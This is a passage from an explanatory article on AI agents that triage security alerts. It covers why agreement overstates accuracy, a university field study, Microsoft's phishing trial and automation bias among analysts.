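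Maggie Musquez, who wrote the article, published a follow-up later in 2026 called *How Elastic's SOC decided to let AI close 12% of cases on its own*. It gives the agents' accuracy at every confidence level and includes the query behind the figures, so that other SOCs can run it on their own cases.

Breaking accuracy down by confidence is a sensible way to decide what to automate, if the accuracy figures are sound. If "accuracy" again means agreement with the analyst's closure, one-click approvals will raise it. They may raise it most for high-confidence verdicts, which people are probably least inclined to check and which are the obvious candidates for automatic closing. The measure will not cover cases that the agents close alone, because those cases will have no analyst's verdict to compare with.

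In another article about the system, Elastic explains that fixed database queries in its SOC close obvious false positives before they reach the agents, without using a model. The 92% comes from comparing fields in case records, so it would not cover alerts closed before anyone opens a case.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

Suppose that analysts approve a share u of the model's verdicts without checking them. They investigate the rest and always reach the right answer. If the model's accuracy is a, then:

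agreement = u + (1 − u) × a

Every unchecked verdict counts as agreement, whether or not it is right. If analysts approve 60% unchecked and the model is 80% accurate, agreement is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8, or 92%:

| Model's accuracy | All verdicts checked | 60% approved unchecked | 80% approved unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 84% | 92% |
| 80% | 80% | 92% | 96% |

In the bottom row, agreement rises from 80% to 96% even though the model does not improve. Agreement also reaches 92% in the top row, where the model is wrong 40% of the time.

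These numbers are an illustration, not an estimate for Elastic. The one-click button came after the rise to 92%, so it cannot have caused the rise. Better context probably made the agents more accurate, since a rule's investigation guide and a user's leaving date are useful evidence.

Even without the button, agreement could have risen faster than accuracy. While analysts were ignoring the summaries, their closures were close to independent of the agents' verdicts. Once the summaries became worth reading, analysts saw those verdicts before choosing their own. The agents also had access to analysts' closures of similar cases, which helps them predict the next closure even if the earlier ones were mistaken. If analysts close nearly every case from a rule as a false positive, an agent that always gives that answer will agree with them nearly every time.

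A SOC can measure the difference by hiding the model's verdict on a random share of cases until the analyst has decided. With 200 such cases and 80% agreement, the margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points, small enough to distinguish 80% from 92%. The hidden cases would still not reveal mistakes that the model and the analyst both make. A single percentage also doesn't show whether the disagreements are harmless alerts that the model marked for escalation or attacks that it marked for closure.

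### What analysts did with an agent's drafts

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), a field study in a university SOC, shows what can affect an agreement figure. Banstola, Irving and colleagues spent 14 months in the SOC, where two of them worked as junior analysts. They built an agent, the Companion, that investigated tickets and drafted the closing reports. It ran on small models inside the university and could read records but not change them. An analyst still had to close every ticket.

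The researchers compared the Companion's drafts with the reports six other analysts filed on 108 tickets between April and July 2026. These analysts chose when to use the Companion, and three of them handled 100 of the tickets. The six analysts reused at least part of the draft on 91% of tickets but kept its verdict on only 67%. On 34 tickets they removed the recommended action, often leaving the rest of the report almost unchanged. They never added a stronger action.

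The totals in the study are enough to work out how the verdicts changed:

| Companion's verdict | Analyst: benign | Analyst: uncertain | Analyst: malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious | 7 | 1 | 22 |

Analysts changed 36 verdicts, and 34 of the changes made the ticket less alarming. They accepted all 38 of the benign verdicts.

Many of the changes show useful local knowledge. Fifteen of the 26 "uncertain" tickets that analysts closed as benign involved the same kind of network tunnel. The Companion could not determine whether it was dangerous, but the analysts knew that students often set up such tunnels on their own devices. Analysts also changed seven verdicts from malicious to benign. The researchers call one of those verdicts a clear error by the Companion, which had treated a malware sample in the alert's reference links as something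 found on the computer. They consider the other six judgement calls.

The 38 benign verdicts are harder to interpret. They may all have been correct, since most alerts are harmless and the analysts picked which tickets to give the Companion. But if one of them was a missed attack, nobody corrected it. Banstola and colleagues point out that the analysts had seen the Companion's reasoning and so could not judge its accuracy independently. They suggest hiring other analysts to redo some of the tickets.

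They also found that analysts cared a great deal about being able to check the evidence. For the first four weeks, the Companion reported its search results as text, and analysts used it on only three tickets. One insisted on repeating every search by hand. The researchers then had the software attach a screenshot of each result, which the model could not have invented because it could produce only text. Analysts used the Companion for nearly half of all tickets in the last four weeks and kept at least some of the screenshots 90% of the time.

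A screenshot proves what a search returned, but not that the agent ran the right searches. In ALERT-BENCH, many wrong closures followed searches that found nothing, and analysts who check only the screenshots would miss that kind of error.

Banstola and colleagues think their observations ease the worry that analysts will trust AI too much. The analysts rejected some verdicts, and one caught an invented internet domain by asking where it had come from. However, they were experienced staff using an experimental tool, the Companion, at their own risk, and the researchers note that behaviour might change if managers officially approved it. Near the end, one analyst said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion", and on 91 of the 108 tickets the analyst sent it no messages after the opening request.

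The drafts also affect the labels. On 26 tickets, the analyst deleted the Companion's expression of doubt before filing the report. Where the analyst had good reason to be sure, this improved the record. But a later model will receive a confident verdict, signed by a person, alongside text that an agent mostly wrote, and nothing in the ticket shows how much the person checked.

### Microsoft's trial with deliberately wrong verdicts

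Measuring how often people accept a wrong verdict requires cases with known answers. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested this for a Microsoft product that classifies emails that staff report as possible phishing. It closes the emails it labels harmless, so analysts see only those it labels malicious.

In the trial, 167 security analysts from outside Microsoft each judged 25 real emails. One group saw the agent's verdict and explanation for each email, and a control group worked without AI. A third group saw the emails in the order the agent had chosen but did not know AI was involved. The analysts' pay depended on both speed and accuracy, and they earned four times as many points for correctly identifying a malicious email as for correctly identifying a harmless one.

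The agent had judged every email in the collection correctly, so Bono created errors by reversing some verdicts and attaching a plausible explanation to each. Each analyst's 25 emails included one malicious email marked "not malicious" and one harmless email marked "malicious". Bono told the group with AI that about 95% of "not malicious" verdicts and 80% of "malicious" ones were correct, which was true of the emails they received.

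The table shows how often each group misjudged the emails:

| Agent's verdict | Email | Wrong with AI | Wrong without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | 12% | 18% |
| Malicious | Harmless | 54% | 48% |
| Not malicious | Harmless | 14% | 35% |
| Not malicious | Malicious | 46% | 17% |

Seeing a wrong "not malicious" verdict nearly tripled the share of analysts who missed the malicious email. Bono found no significant change in either kind of error when the agent called an email malicious, and analysts with AI spent 53% longer on malicious emails than the control group. They evidently didn't approve every verdict automatically, but they were less careful when the agent called an email safe.

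This is partly reasonable, because 95% of those verdicts were right. The control group caught more of the malicious emails but also called 35% of the harmless ones malicious. The "not malicious" verdict may have made people less willing to call an email malicious without making them much worse at telling the two kinds apart. A SOC that fears missed attacks has the same problem either way.

Bono concludes that having people review the emails the agent labels harmless has little benefit, because they usually agree with the agent. But when the agent wrongly labelled malicious emails harmless, the analysts who saw that verdict still caught 54% of them. Without review, the SOC would catch none of them at this stage.

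Suppose that staff report 1,000 emails, of which 120 are malicious, and the agent has 80% precision and recall. It marks 880 emails as harmless, including 24 malicious ones. If analysts review all 880 and can see the agent's verdict, then going by the trial's figures they would catch about 13 of the 24. At the earlier price of $25 per review, that costs $22,000, or about $1,700 for each malicious email caught. The analysts would also wrongly flag about 120 harmless emails, which somebody would have to investigate. Whether the review is worthwhile depends on how much a missed phishing email costs, not on how often analysts agree with the agent.

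In the trial, reviewers who did not see the agent's verdict caught 83% of the malicious emails it had marked as safe, while reviewers who saw the verdict caught 54%. An audit that displays the model's verdict would therefore underestimate how many attacks the model misses. These rates may not carry over to a SOC, because each analyst saw only one such email and Bono created the errors artificially. Emails that fool a real agent may also be harder for people to catch.

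The product's main benefit was speed. If the agent made no mistakes and analysts skipped the emails it labelled harmless, they found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group. With an 80% accurate agent and more malicious emails, they found 3.1 times as many. Most of this gain came from reading fewer harmless emails.

The effect on missed attacks is less certain. Analysts with a perfect agent caught 88% of malicious emails, compared with 79% for the control group. With an agent that catches 80%, they caught 70%. Bono reports no significant loss, because the gap narrowed to 4 percentage points after adjustment for experience and could have been due to chance. But the trial also aimed to test whether recall stays within 3 points of manual work, and the result is too uncertain to show whether it does. Since analysts confirmed 88% of the malicious emails that the agent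 flagged, the agent would have to catch about 90% for analysts using it to match the control group.

### Time saved, and time people think they saved

In other trials, AI assistants also sped up security work and often improved the answers. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Microsoft Copilot for Security* (2024), Edelman, Bono and colleagues tested an assistant on four tasks, including summarising an incident and explaining a suspicious script. *Selected Copilot Experiments* (Edelman, 2024) reports that 149 novices who took part were 44% more accurate on multiple-choice questions with the assistant, and 26% faster at the same accuracy. Security professionals benefited less.

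Novices with the assistant believed it had saved them 38 minutes, but the saving estimated from the experiment was 5 minutes. This casts doubt on estimates based on people's own impressions. Banstola and colleagues, for example, estimate that the Companion saved its main users 30–50% of the time per ticket. They had no record of how long the analysts took without it, so they relied on what the analysts told them.

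A related Microsoft trial, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (2024), found that the assistant made IT administrators 35% more accurate and cut the time they took by 30%. These administrators manage computers and accounts and do not triage alerts.

The Cloud Security Alliance (2025), an industry association, compared SOC analysts who used an AI investigation product with others who did not. Those with the product were 45–61% faster and 22–29% more accurate, and their work remained complete and detailed even when they were tired. The test used only two alerts, both of which a SOC had supposedly already escalated, so it shows that AI can help people investigate a suspicious alert, but not whether they would notice an alert that had been wrongly closed.

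Microsoft has also studied data from working SOCs. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024) compared 89 organisations that had adopted Microsoft's assistant with 88 similar ones that had not, using 95,522 incidents that analysts resolved within 12 hours of opening them. There was no significant difference in the first two months after adoption, but in the third month adopters resolved incidents 30% faster than expected from the comparison group.

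Bono and colleagues warn that the assistant may not be the reason analysts resolved incidents faster. For instance, an organisation might buy it and hire more analysts at the same time. The study also measured only how quickly analysts resolved incidents, not whether their verdicts were right. Analysts who approve verdicts without reading them will also resolve incidents faster.

### Looking for something that is almost never there

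People are worse at spotting things that rarely appear. In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) tested this by giving participants 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. The attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate.

The better a filter is at removing attacks before people see them, the rarer the remaining attacks become, and the more likely people are to miss them. Sawyer and Hancock call this a "prevalence paradox".

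Alert triage removes mainly harmless alerts, so the effect differs between escalated and closed alerts. In the earlier example, attacks make up 0.5% of all 10,000 alerts, 1.1% of the 4,000 that the model escalates and 0.08% of the 6,000 that it closes. Analysts reviewing escalated alerts therefore see attacks about twice as often as they would without triage. Auditors of closed alerts see one attack in every 1,200 alerts, a far lower rate than in the experiment.

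Audits are therefore less reliable when attacks are rare. The earlier figure of about 3,000 reviews to rule out a 0.1% rate of missed attacks holds only if auditors recognise every attack they see. If they recognise 83%, as the control group did with the emails that Microsoft's agent had supposedly missed, they need about 3,600 reviews. If they recognise 54%, as the analysts who saw the wrong verdict did, they need about 5,500. A fifth of the emails in that trial were malicious, so auditors who almost never see an attack might do worse than either group.

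A SOC could also secretly plant known attacks in the audit sample. This would make attacks less rare for reviewers, and the SOC could use the share of planted attacks they recognise to correct its estimate.

### Fatigue on one side, lost skill on the other

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated verdict and discount evidence against it. To judge how much it matters, a SOC needs to compare the mistakes it causes with those people make without automation.

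Human reviewers also make considerable errors. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that investigate security incidents, states that experienced analysts typically detect 85–90% of real attacks when they are short of time and information. It cites only "SOC operational data" for this range, so the figures are rough. In Bono's trial, the analysts without AI missed 21% of malicious emails, and more than half of the emails they called malicious were harmless. They were judging only 25 emails, while the staff of the Illinois supercomputing centre faced roughly 1,500 alerts each per day. If a SOC insists on manual review of every alert at that volume, its analysts will tire or some alerts will go unopened.

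Returning to fully manual triage is therefore not a safe default. But a model's mistakes can do more damage than a tired analyst's, because it will tend to repeat them on every similar alert. Two analysts may disagree about an alert, which shows that the correct label is uncertain. If both start from the model's verdict, they are more likely to make the same mistake.

In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), a study of SOC practitioners' views on language models, participants ranked over-reliance above invented information as a concern. They worried mainly that an over-trusted model might dismiss attacks, whereas earlier studies had found more concern about false alarms. Many still wanted to adopt the models, citing pressure from competitors.

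The evidence about skill loss is weaker, and much of it comes from outside security. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by independent experts for governments, warns that automation bias undermines competence because it discourages people from reasoning and checking for themselves. *Trusting the Tool* cites research on office work with language models in which fluent help left people feeling they understood a great deal when they had learned the least.

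The university SOC shows how this could happen in triage. Most of its analysts are students, who work there for one to two years partly to learn the job. Their managers gave the Companion only to experienced staff, who already knew which odd-looking traffic was normal on campus. That knowledge let them settle the tickets about network tunnels. New analysts who start by approving drafts may take longer to learn this, which would leave the SOC with fewer people able to correct the agent. But one of the main users said that the Companion took over the boring steps and left more time for analysis, which could build skill.

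Neither the field study nor Bono's trial can settle the matter, because neither tested the analysts again without AI. Each analyst in the trial judged a single set of 25 emails, and the Companion was available for only about four months. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* calls for experiments in which junior and senior analysts triage alerts under time pressure, with and without a language model. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* describes a planned study with 40 people, 15 of them practitioners, but so far reports only simulations.

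Elastic's two articles are a rare public account of one SOC reducing human review in steps. Analysts at first ignored the agents, then moved to one-click approval, and finally 12% of cases were closed automatically. The first article tracks agreement throughout. To measure how each step affected the number of missed attacks, the SOC would also have needed a blind audit before and after it, with enough cases to detect a change.

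The *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests two general remedies for automation bias: giving people accurate expectations of how a system performs, and addressing the mental shortcuts that lead them to accept its output. Bono's trial suggests that an accurate overall figure is not enough. The analysts knew that about one in 20 "not malicious" verdicts was wrong, and nearly half still missed the error that mattered. Telling analysts which kinds of alert the model gets wrong might help more, but a SOC can learn that only from independent labels.

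The report also notes that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. A SOC controls at least two of these. It can require analysts to give a reason in their own words before they close a high-risk case, and it can give them a small random share of alerts each week without the model's verdict. Those alerts would keep analysts in practice, supply independent labels, and show how much less often analysts agree with the model when they have not seen its answer.
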